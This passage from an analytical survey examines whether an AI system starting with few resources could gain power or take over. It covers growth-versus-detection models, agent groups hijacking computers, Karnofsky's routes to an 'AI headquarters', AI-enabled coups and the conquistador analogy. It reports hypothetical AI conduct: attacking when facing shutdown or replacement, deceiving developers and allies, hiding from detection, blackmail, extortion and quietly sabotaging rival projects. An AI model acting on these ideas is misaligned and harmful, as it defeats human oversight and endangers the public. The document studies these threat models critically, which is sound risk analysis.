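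Sotala also expected one crucial capability to help a system gain others. The system could use social manipulation to find collaborators with skills it lacked, or break into computers to find material for blackmail. As in Bostrom's account, gaining capabilities this way depends on outsiders. But a system that aims only to cause great damage can stop gaining capabilities much earlier than one that aims to rule.

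### Acting before victory is certain

Bostrom's scenario has the system wait until it is strong enough to win. Sotala used a simple model from the researcher Carl Shulman to explain why another system might not wait. Let P be the system's estimate of its chance of success if it attacks, and let U be the value it places on each outcome. A system that chooses rationally will attack if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

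Suppose a system values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation with humans at 60. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 percent. Now suppose a rival AI is likely to take over soon and end everything the system is trying to achieve. Continued cooperation might then be worth only 5, and the system would attack with any chance above 5 percent, even though it had not become any stronger.

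The same thing could happen if the system expected its developers to shut it down or replace it. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many developers build systems that are not very capable and do not share human values. Each expects to lose if it attacks, but to do even worse if it waits for a more powerful rival to act. Several cause catastrophes before people contain them.

A system that relied on power stations, chip factories and human workers would endanger itself by attacking the economy that supplies them. Sotala thought an attack would be more likely if the system could spare the infrastructure it needed, rebuild what it destroyed, hide from retaliation or count on allies for protection. Most of these conditions concern resources, so a system with very few resources may have little to gain from a violent attack even if it is capable of one.

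A system might also act early without trying to take over the world. Sotala suggested that it could be aiming for more freedom to act, or for a better chance of resisting takeovers by stronger AI systems. It could extort resources by threatening limited damage.

### A lower bar, but for a different outcome

Sotala considered it unnecessarily strong to assume that an AI system will gain a decisive strategic advantage, since a system could cause a catastrophe without one. He is right that AI could do enormous harm this way. Even someone who thinks an AI system could never dominate the world has reason to worry about one that could kill ten million people. But his argument doesn't show that domination would be any easier. A system with a major strategic advantage could be as far from ruling the world as today's nuclear powers are.

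A major advantage could still help a system gain a decisive one. Extortion is another way to convert an ability into resources, although the victims must give in and the system must survive their response. A catastrophe could also weaken institutions and make it harder for governments to work together. Sotala thought this might leave the world more vulnerable to the next AI system that escaped control, which need not be the one that caused the catastrophe.

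Several systems might also achieve together what none could achieve alone. Sotala describes J. Storrs Hall's suggestion that AI systems would prefer to trade with one another because they could communicate much faster than humans. In Hall's scenario, their combined economy grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to that of about 5 billion in a decade. Each system could then specialize and buy what it lacked from the others, so none would need all six abilities. But they would have to act together against humanity to hold a decisive strategic advantage, and trading partners do not always share aims.

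## How much do starting resources change the odds?

A system with only one or two strong abilities needs time to acquire the rest, and usually money, computers or human help as well. A system that starts with plenty of these resources can move faster and needs less from people. How much this improves its chances depends on how ability and resources combine.

### Why ability and resources multiply

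If power were the sum of ability and resources, a brilliant system with no resources would still be powerful, and an extra computer would be worth as much to a poor programmer as to a good one. It is more realistic to treat power as a joint product:

power = ability × resources

If either ability or resources is close to zero, power is too. The more a system has of one, the more valuable the other becomes. One more unit of resources adds 2 units of power to a system with an ability of 2, and 10 units to a system with an ability of 10.

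Economists use a similar formula for the output of a whole economy. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, writes it as

output = K^α × (X × L)^(1 − α)

where K is capital such as buildings and machines, X is the quality of technology, L is labour, and α is 0.3. An economy with no capital produces nothing, however good its technology. But L is itself a sum of human and AI labour, because Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work that people can. An economy could therefore lose all its human workers and still produce a great deal.

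In general, the effects of two factors multiply when both are necessary and add when one can replace the other. A system that cannot earn money may be able to steal it, so the effects of those two abilities add. The effects of skill and computing hardware multiply, because no amount of skill lets a system run without a computer.

### An illustration: growth and detection

A simple model shows what this implies for a system that starts small. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose that a system's resources grow in proportion to what it already has, so that each month's gain is the product of its current resources and a growth rate that stands for its ability. Suppose also that there is a constant risk that someone will discover the system and stop it. Let R₀ be its starting resources, R* the amount it needs, g its growth rate and h the risk per month. Its resources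 after t months are R₀e^(gt), so

time needed = ln(R* ÷ R₀) ÷ g

The chance that nobody stops the system within t months is e^(−ht). Putting the time needed into this expression gives

chance of success = (R₀ ÷ R*)^(h ÷ g)

Jones (2014) uses the same formula in *Pareto and Piketty* to explain why a few people have enormous incomes. In his model, incomes grow exponentially until death or a competitor ends the growth, so only people whose incomes grow for a long time become very rich.

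In this example, the threshold is $1 trillion, an arbitrary figure, and the risk is 10 percent a month. A system that starts with $1,000 has to double its money about 30 times to reach the threshold, and one that starts with $1 billion has to do so about 10 times.

| Time to double | Chance from $1,000 | Chance from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A year | Virtually none | About 3 in a million |
| A month | 4% | 35% |
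| A week | 48% | 78% |
| A day | 90% | 97% |

With monthly doubling, the small start takes 30 months and the large one 10. With weekly doubling, they take 30 weeks and 10 weeks.

The extra money multiplies the chance of success by about eight if the system doubles its resources monthly but by only 1.6 if it doubles them weekly, so in relative terms it matters less to a more capable system. In percentage points, the benefit is about 30 in both cases. It nearly disappears at the extremes. A system that takes a year to double its resources will almost certainly fail even with a billion dollars, and one that doubles them daily will probably succeed with a thousand. Starting resources therefore make the most difference to systems of moderate ability.

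h and g enter the formula only as a ratio, so halving the risk helps exactly as much as doubling the growth rate. A system that is good at hiding could therefore do as well as one that is good at making money. The choice of threshold matters less than one might expect. Raising it to $10 trillion would cut the chances by about 30 percent for a system that doubles monthly, and by about 8 percent for one that doubles weekly.

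These growth rates are very generous by human standards. In the example with monthly doubling, the growth rate is 6.6 times the risk, while Jones put the ratio for top incomes in the United States at about 0.6. At that ratio, the chance of a thousandfold increase falls from 35 percent to one in 100,000. The model cannot show whether a real AI system could do so much better than people.

### Changing the assumptions

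The constant growth rate is probably too optimistic, because returns often fall as the sum invested grows. A trader who buys a large number of a company's shares, for example, pushes up their price. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and each one after that takes 5 percent longer than the last. The system that starts with $1,000 then needs about 66 months, and its chance falls from 4 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If the system that starts with $1 billion faces the same slow final doublings, it needs about 33 months, and its chance falls from 35 percent to 3 percent. The larger start saves half the time instead of two-thirds, because it skips only the quickest doublings.

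The risk may also rise as the system becomes more visible. If it is 2 percent a month below $1 billion and 20 percent above, a system that doubles its money monthly has a 7 percent chance of success starting from $1,000 and an 11 percent chance starting from $1 billion. The extra money adds only 4 percentage points because both systems have to get through the same ten dangerous months at the end. If detection mainly threatens large systems, how well a system would survive after people noticed it matters more than how much money it started with.

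Speed protects an AI system only if its risk of exposure builds up over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on the dangers of advanced AI, separates "state hazard", which accumulates for every month that a model is in use, from "step hazard", which accumulates with each gain in capability. The same distinction applies to the dangers an AI system faces, because each theft or large purchase might carry its own risk of exposure. If every doubling of its money carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of avoiding exposure is 4 percent starting from $1,000 and 35 percent starting from $1 billion, whether a doubling takes a month or a day. Greater ability would then help only if it made each step safer or more profitable.

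The threshold may also rise as the rest of the world grows. In his model of wealth, Jones subtracts the economy's growth rate from that of a person's fortune to measure how rich the person is compared with everyone else. Similarly, if the threshold rises at a rate w, the system gains on it only at the rate g − w. Ordinary economic growth of a few percent a year would hardly affect a system that doubles monthly, but rivals with advanced AI might grow much faster, and a system that grew no faster than they did would never reach the threshold. If rivals made the threshold double every two months, the system that starts with $1,000 would need 60 months and have a 0.2 percent chance of success, while the system that starts with $1 billion would need 20 months and have a 12 percent chance.

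Real growth is also uneven, and a few early losses can bankrupt a system that starts with little. Suppose a system keeps betting $1,000 at a time at even odds and wins 55 percent of its bets. If it starts with $1,000, it has an 82 percent chance of eventually losing everything. If it starts with $10,000, the chance is 13 percent.

However, there may be more than one attempt. If 25 systems each had a 4 percent chance and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about two in three. The outcomes would probably not be independent, because once people caught one system, they would be on guard against the others.

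### Groups that need a minimum size

In the growth model, even the smallest stake has some chance. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe a situation in which a small group can expect to shrink and a large one to grow, although their members are equally able. They consider AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. The group loses members when defenders shut them down, for instance, or when their computing budgets run out. If N is the number of agents, the expected change during one round of attempts is approximately

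change in N = N × (κp − μ)

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents that a success adds for each existing one, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in each round. The group grows if p is greater than μ ÷ κ.

If the agents work separately, p depends only on how capable each of them is. A thousand incapable agents decline at the same rate as ten. If they work together and share what they find, p rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka model the task as a search through many possible sequences of actions, and derive

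p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of size N₀, and β measures how much the agents gain from collaboration. Setting p(N) equal to μ ÷ κ gives the critical size:

critical size = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − μ ÷ κ)]^(1 ÷ β)

In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs to succeed 20 percent of the time to replace its losses, so it shrinks. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group's size removes only about 2.4 percent of the remaining failures, but these gains add up, and any group larger than about 463 agents succeeds often enough to grow.

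The critical size is very sensitive to β. Doubling β would lower it to about 86, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400. Nobody has measured β for this task, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing group of agents is near the threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published tests of groups on cybersecurity tasks used at most 16 agents. The developer might therefore supply the starting number of agents, so the agents would not need to build it up themselves.

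The model leaves out two limits on growth. It assumes that computers to break into never become scarce, and that defenders are no more likely to find a given member of a large group than of a small one. Crawley and Tanaka say that both assumptions could be relaxed. If losses rose quickly enough as the group grew, a group above the critical number might grow for a while and then level off, or there might be no critical number.

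### Taking from the weak first

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans examined a system that starts with no resources and can get them only from people weaker than itself. He used Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and placed it in what economists call a jungle economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker.

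Gans ranked people by strength s, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. A person of strength s owns f(s), and it costs the AI c(s) to reach that strength. The AI chooses the strength y that leaves it with the most after costs:

net gain = (everything owned by people weaker than y) − c(y)

The AI takes everything if, at every level of strength, f(s) is greater than the extra resources needed to become slightly stronger. But it can only use resources it has already taken to increase its strength, so Gans requires that the first step need no resources. The AI might manage that step by persuading people or trading services with them.

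An example with invented numbers shows why a system might get stuck. Let the world's resources total 1, with f(s) = 2s, so that the weak own little and the strong own a lot. Suppose reaching strength y requires spending y ÷ 2. Taking everything would yield 1 and require only 0.5. However, people weaker than y own y² in total, which is less than y ÷ 2 until y reaches one-half. An AI starting with nothing therefore couldn't fund the early steps, even though it would gain more than it spent by completing them all. It would need an initial stake of one-sixteenth of the world's resources to cover the largest shortfall. If the weak owned more or early gains in strength required less spending, it might need no stake.

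Gans doubted that the paperclip AI would try to gain power even if it had enough resources to do so. He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in power. The paperclip AI would then face the same problem as its human makers. The specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI, and might take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain still more power. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the specialist on. It could safely create AIs that specialize in research, but it would have to obtain its resources through voluntary trade.

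This is a serious difficulty for a system that cannot control its successors, but Gans accepted that his conclusion depends on the assumption about specialists. If a system can become more powerful while keeping its original goals, the danger returns. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes this harder case, in which the system is strong enough to control any AIs it creates. He finds a different reason for a weaker system to trade, which is that it depends on people for things it could lose by stealing from them. In his basic model, the system gains more from theft than from trade if the theft goes unpunished, but less if people respond with fines, limits on electricity and computing power, or the loss of internet access.

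Gans also leaves out cooperation among people, since nobody in his model can form a coalition. In reality, police, courts and armies protect the weak, and the strong might intervene long before the AI reached them. The model also doesn't account for time or the chance of detection, so an AI that gains power slowly does as well as one that gains it quickly. This makes succeeding from a small start look easier than it would be.

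Some models leave out the effect of starting resources on an AI's chance of winning. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a 2026 paper, assumes that an AI that confronts humans always succeeds, and represents the conflict as a one-time cost. This makes it simpler to study when an AI would want to rebel, but it also means that a system with a thousand dollars is as certain to win as a system with an army.

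### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma's report is about competition between two economies, a leader and a follower, once AI can do any human job. He asks when a temporary lead becomes a "decisive economic advantage", meaning that the gap widens by itself and the follower can no longer close it through its own policies. A leader with this advantage would not necessarily be able to dominate the follower by force.

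The model follows the gaps between the two economies in technology (x), use of AI (z), hardware (h) and income (y), all on a logarithmic scale. The leader begins with a head start that fades after a set time. From then on, the gaps change as follows:

- rate of change of x = λx × x + β × z
- rate of change of z = λz × z + ρ × x − τ × (z − h)
- rate of change of h = λh × h + μ × y

Each λ describes how a gap changes by itself. If λ is negative, the gap tends to close, perhaps because the follower copies the leader. The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages more use (ρ), and a richer economy buys more hardware (μ). The τ term applies only when z is greater than h, and slows the spread of AI when there is too little hardware to run it. In that case, the technology gap also responds to h instead of z, because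 only AI that is running produces experience.

When there is enough hardware and both λx and λz are negative, the lead grows if

β × ρ > λx × λz

Two of Sytsma's examples, which give the leader the same advantages for six months, show how much depends on this condition. In the "scaling wall" example, β × ρ is 0.005 and λx × λz is 0.0625, so the lead soon disappears. In the "development flywheel" example, the figures are 0.81 and 0.04, and the gap becomes enormous within twenty years, even though hardware is in limited supply. The condition does not include the size of the original lead, so even a tiny lead eventually becomes large if leads tend to grow, and a large one fades if they tend to shrink.

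Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment responded quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for fast investment first, then slow.

| Head start | Lead eventually fades | Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
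| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start had little effect on how often the lead faded, but it made an extreme gap within twenty years more likely. About 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps occurred in simulations with a positive λx, where better AI directly speeds up further AI development. In most of the others, the leader spent its extra income on hardware.

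These percentages are not real-world probabilities, and Sytsma says that his results are not forecasts. He drew λx evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. Anyone who thinks self-reinforcing progress is less likely than that should expect fewer extreme gaps. Sytsma also describes the ranges for several other values as speculative.

The simulations also suggest that late resistance works poorly against a leader whose AI is improving itself. In Sytsma's test, the follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong package of measures against the leader's technology and hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12 percent of the cases with a positive λx, compared with 93 percent of the other cases.

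The report assumes that people stay in control of their AI systems, so it cannot describe a takeover directly. It also starts with two complete economies, each with its own workers, factories and infrastructure. A system with $1,000 would start far behind. Several of the mechanisms that help Sytsma's leader would work against it, because its richer opponents could buy more hardware, run more AI and learn more from using it. To overtake them, the system would need an advantage that grew faster than theirs, such as a much better method of improving itself.

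### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, divide the problem into conditions instead of tracing growth over time. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause a failure. Engineers use fault trees to analyse the safety of systems such as nuclear power plants. An AND gate means that several events must all happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

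According to their tree, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build an AI that can do this.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins these conditions, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance of the first condition multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If any condition is impossible, so is the catastrophe.

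Containment fails if the AI becomes superintelligent despite any limits on its takeoff and either escapes confinement or was never confined. Abundant hardware can cause a takeoff, but so can faster hardware or better software alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three has an independent 30 percent chance of causing a takeoff. The chance that at least one does is 66 percent. Without abundant hardware it is still 51 percent, so a shortage of computers would make a takeoff less likely but would not rule it out.

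Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought estimating them properly would take much more research. Each condition in their fault tree is either true or false. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, notes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for decisions such as setting risk thresholds or choosing between safety measures. A fault tree without numbers can help people find places to intervene, but they can't use it to estimate how much safer a system with less money or hardware would be.

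The tree does not include a system's starting money, allies or position in a company or government. Barrett and Baum define containment as anything that keeps a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so an uncontained superintelligence has one by definition. The model therefore omits the period when an escaped system might still be poor and vulnerable.

In a footnote about hardware, they briefly consider how long that period might last. They suggest that an AI that can get more computers than its designers intended might be able to take over much of the world's supply at once. If so, the number of computers it started with would hardly matter. If computer owners could defend or disconnect their machines, the AI would have to expand in stages, and each stage would give people another chance to stop it.

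## Can more resources make up for less ability, or the reverse?

If power is the product of ability and resources, a system with half the ability of another can match it with twice the resources. In practice, the trade-off is less exact because extra computers or helpers speed up only some tasks. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used the history of European conquest to argue that a small force can take over a large region with only modest advantages in technology and skill.

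### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky started from the fact that training an AI system, the one-time process of creating it, takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of human-level AI by comparison with biology. He supposed that the first system able to do anything a person can do from a remote computer would arrive around 2036. Training it would take 10^30 calculations, and running one copy would take 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power that trained the system could then run it for

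10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

which is about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to add to their number by earning money to rent hardware and by finding ways to run on less of it.

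One reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that anyone who could raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once it had worked.

His figures describe 2036, and training runs in the mid-2020s have used far less computing power. A run of 10^27 calculations, a thousandth of what he assumed, would give about 300,000 copies for a year. If each copy also took a tenth of the computing power he assumed, there would be 3 million. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, estimates that an AI company could afford to run 1 billion to 10 billion copies by 2030 if AI had by then become as efficient as the human brain. The lower figure is three times Karnofsky's, for a date six years earlier.

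For comparison, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem, and Karnofsky's 300 million is 30,000 times that number. But those agents were working together, and the copies that a company runs for its customers don't all work together.

### What numbers can and cannot replace

Extra copies are most useful for work that divides easily. Let s be the share of a project that has to happen in strict sequence, and N the number of equally able workers. The project then goes faster by a factor of

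speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Amdahl's law limits how much extra workers can speed up a project when part of the work must be done in sequence. If that part is 1 percent of the work, the speed-up can never exceed 100, whatever the number of workers. 300 million copies of an AI system would still need at least a year to finish a project that would take one copy a century. Many steps towards power have to wait for something other than thought, such as building a factory, getting the result of an experiment or gaining a politician's trust.

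Running many copies can also make up for a lack of skill when failures do little harm and success is easy to recognize. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw in a program, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of finding it. The real chance would probably be lower, since copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. This method would work badly for recruiting generals to a conspiracy, because the first general to refuse could expose it.

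Karnofsky, however, imagined copies with the abilities of unusually well-paid scientists, software engineers and financial traders. His argument therefore shows how a takeover might happen without superintelligence, but it offers much less support for the idea that a vast number of mediocre systems could take over.

An obvious objection is that software has no body, and people could switch off the servers it runs on. Karnofsky accepted that this would make a takeover harder. The systems would need what he called an AI headquarters, a property where they could run servers and build equipment in safety, and he suggested several ways to get one:

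- Human allies could buy or rent the property, so that on paper it belonged to people.
- Systems inside a company could exploit its security flaws and make it look as if they were doing their assigned work, while they used its servers for their own plans.
- They could threaten political leaders or the heads of companies.
- If they already operated drones and other weapons, they could defend some territory or offer a government their help in exchange for protection.

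Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

All these methods require persuasion, hacking or military skill, so having many copies does not remove the need for ability. They also require secrecy, which may be harder to keep with many copies than with few. If people caught a few copies plotting, they could inspect or shut down the rest.

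Karnofsky assumed that the systems would coordinate against humanity and asked what would happen then. He thought that a balance of power between companies and governments would offer little protection, because the outcome would depend on the total strength of AI systems against that of people. Readers questioned whether the systems would coordinate, and one suggested that even a small difference in goals might break up cooperation between powerful systems. Karnofsky thought common goals were reasonably likely if developers built all the systems by very similar methods. Without common goals, the systems would not act as the single unit that a decisive strategic advantage requires.

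### Resources that people hand over

Karnofsky expected people to create most of the copies themselves, because running them would be profitable. Sotala likewise pointed out that a system need not escape if its developers decide to set it free or put it in charge of something. He gave five reasons why they might:

- They could make more money that way, or fear losing to competitors who had already done it.
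- They could be criminals or terrorists.
- They could have ethical or philosophical objections to keeping it confined.
- They could be confident that it was safe, either because it seemed too weak to do harm or because they trusted its values.
- They could be desperate, for example because they were about to die and had nothing to lose.

The resources people give an AI system would vary a great deal. Commercial pressure might lead a major corporation to give a system control of its staff and money. A dying person could perhaps release a system, but would probably have few resources to give it.

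A system could also gain power while officially remaining confined. Sotala imagined one that only advises a company. Its advice has always been right, so no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. In his fictional example, Google follows such an adviser's recommendations on products and strategy and becomes too powerful for society to restrain. The adviser also writes code that few people understand, and this code finds and quietly sabotages other AI projects.

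To reach this position, the adviser needs better business judgement than the executives, but it does not need to earn money, steal computers or escape confinement. The executives can still overrule it, and they have a reason to do so if they notice that its advice no longer serves the company. It can therefore pursue its own aims only where they cannot tell good advice from self-serving advice. The sabotage also takes considerable hacking skill, which no corporate position provides.

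In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report for the research organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish the affordances people give a system from the permissions they give it. Affordances are the system's means of affecting the world, such as software to send email or create cloud computing accounts. Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take. A system might be able to read a social media site but have no permission to post there, or have permission to post but no connection to the site. The setting also matters, since a system that transcribes old documents for an army poses less danger than one that works in the army's targeting system.

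Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an advanced system has enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself. This state can exist before anything has gone wrong. Loss of control then needs a trigger, such as an ordinary malfunction or misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. People could create a state of vulnerability by giving a system broad access because it is useful, or a system could create one by getting around its restrictions. Stix and colleagues consider it implausible that society will avoid this state indefinitely, given the economic and strategic pressure to use AI more widely.

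The definition requires both access and capability, but it doesn't specify how much of one can replace how much of the other. Stix and colleagues write that nobody can yet say which capabilities would be enough, or at what level, so they recommend limiting what can be limited now, for example by giving a system only the permissions its task requires. This should make a system of any given ability less dangerous, as long as the restrictions hold. They accept that a more advanced system might find a way past the restrictions or persuade people to lift them.

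A state of vulnerability is also easier to reach than a decisive strategic advantage, because a system with access to a power grid could cause a disaster just by malfunctioning.

### Allies in high office

A human ally could supply an office that other people obey, which software has difficulty acquiring. Forethought expects the greatest danger to come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. It describes three ways AI could help one of them seize a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could keep the best AI for designing weapons, planning and hacking to themselves.

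Coup plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse or inform on them. If AI systems did the work of these people, one of the main obstacles to a coup would disappear. A leader would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

Forethought assumes AI that is better than the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. However, the leader's position leaves the AI with less to do. It does not need to find its own computers, hide its existence or persuade anyone to give it weapons. In one scenario in the report, a head of state gets the army to adopt robots that obey him even when his orders are illegal. Those robots have to fight well, but they need no political skill.

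In such a coup, a person takes power. Forethought adds that if the AI systems were only pretending to be loyal, they might later take power from the person they had helped. An AI system with its own aims could gain an army this way without building one. But it would have to deceive its ally from the beginning, since no one would plan a coup with an obviously disobedient system. It would also control only one country at first. Forethought thinks the new rulers could go on to dominate the world if rapid AI progress had made that country far stronger than any other.

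*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule six months after his coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 percent. The paper suggests that an AI system could one day organize something similar by coordinating people remotely. The coup shows that electoral support does little to protect a government when the army turns against it. It is a weaker precedent for remote coordination, because the plotters already commanded the troops, while an AI system would first have to win over the officers or take their place.

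### Three conquests by small forces

Kokotajlo instead asked how small a force can be and still conquer a large region. He looked at three commanders from the same part of Europe and the same few decades.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Mexico, 1519–21 | Peru, from 1532 | Indian Ocean, from 1506 |
| European force | About 500 at landing, 1,000 at the final assault | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
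| Opponents | An empire of several million, with 80,000 to 300,000 warriors at the final assault | An even larger empire | Several richer states, some with more cannons than he had |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final assault | Several Inca generals and their forces | Forces from local rivals of his enemies |
| Result | Fall of the capital, Tenochtitlan | Spanish rule through puppet emperors, complete by 1572 | Control of major ports, but not of inland empires |

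Cortés and Pizarro each used deception to get close to an emperor, took him hostage and gave orders through him. Cortés had set out illegally, and midway through his campaign the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. He left 200 men to guard the emperor, defeated the new arrivals in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. When the people of Tenochtitlan later rose against him, he fled the city with heavy losses, then returned the next year with a much larger army of allies.

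Kokotajlo credited these victories partly to technology. The Europeans had better ships, armour and cannons, and the Aztecs and Incas had never seen horses, steel or gunpowder. But he did not think technology alone was enough. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better.

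He guessed that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy. The commanders made ambitious plans that worked, found allies quickly and judged well when they could break a promise. He attributed this skill to experience rather than unusual talent. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for over a century.

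From this he concluded that an AI system might not need revolutionary weapons if it were about as far ahead of its opponents in cunning as the commanders were ahead of theirs. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence work and propaganda might be enough. He also noted that the conquerors fought among themselves throughout, so AI systems might be able to defeat people even while competing with each other.

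In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later that year, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a process of convincing people to obey. A small force does not have to defeat everyone at once, because each victory brings in new allies for the next battle, and former enemies may join too. An army of 500 has to double fewer than eight times to reach 100,000. If winning reliably attracts more support, the invaders' own strength is therefore a poor predictor of how far they can go.

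### How well the explanation holds up

Historians tend to reject the question Kokotajlo asked. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated massive empires. The books describe complex alliances in which each party had its own aims. Peoples such as the Totonacs and the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found them useful against the ruling power. Stefan Rinke, in one of these books, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, similarly reports that native people saw a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

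Kokotajlo already gave allies a large role, so part of this supports him. But the army that made the final assault did not start with few resources. It had between 80 and 200 allied warriors for every Spaniard, and the allies were fighting over their own grievances. The example instead shows that the Spaniards, with very little, could hold the alliance together and end up in charge of it. They ended up in charge by betraying the treaties they had made.

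The evidence for superior cunning is weaker. ICT, a news outlet that covers Indigenous peoples, reports that Restall considers it a myth that the Aztecs lost because their enemies outwitted them. The Aztecs were experienced diplomats, and he blames their defeat on disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. Kokotajlo called his explanation a non-expert guess. If Restall is right, only one of the two pieces of evidence from Mexico still supports the idea that ability can replace resources.

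Historians also disagree about how much technology mattered. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, describe the wars in Mexico and Peru as deeply unequal because the defenders were unfamiliar with steel weapons, handguns and efficient cannons. They argue that a slight military advantage was decisive only against technologically isolated societies. Asian armies had firearms and steel swords, so 168 men could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire as Pizarro's men brought down the Incas. *Myths of military revolution*, an article in the European Journal of International Relations, attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local support and, above all, to the Europeans' deference to powerful states they could not defeat. It gives military innovation almost no weight.

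Both accounts limit what one can infer from Afonso. His case matters most to Kokotajlo's argument because he faced opponents with similar weapons and had no help from epidemics. But he set out to hold ports, and World History Encyclopedia records that he captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz but failed to take Aden, which linked the Indian Ocean to the Red Sea. His small advantage gained him a chain of coastal strongholds. Cortés and Pizarro conquered whole empires, but with what Subrahmanyam and Parker consider a large advantage in weapons, so on their view none of the three conquered an entire empire with only a small advantage.

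Disease is the hardest factor to weigh. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* links the epidemic to the collapse of Aztec resistance, and the Incas were suffering from plague and civil war when Pizarro arrived. After critics raised the point, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this qualification after reading three long histories. He argued that even if disease had killed nine people in ten, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Matthew Barnett, one of the critics, replied that a society with such losses also loses its chain of command, so its power falls much further than its population.

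The order of events gives each of them some support. Cortés had captured the emperor and found powerful allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. By then he had also lost the capital, and he retook it only after the epidemic.

There is also a risk of counting only the successful expeditions. Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve others wandered around the Americas, found little and starved or otherwise died out, and that Cortés and Pizarro both came close to the same end. Dyck's review describes another kind of failure, the 1534 expedition led by Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of Cortés's campaign, to conquer the northern part of the Inca empire. Alvarado had experience, weapons and more than a thousand Indigenous conscripts, but many of his people died in the snow of the Andes, and he then discovered that another Spaniard had arrived first.

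### What an AI system would share with the conquerors

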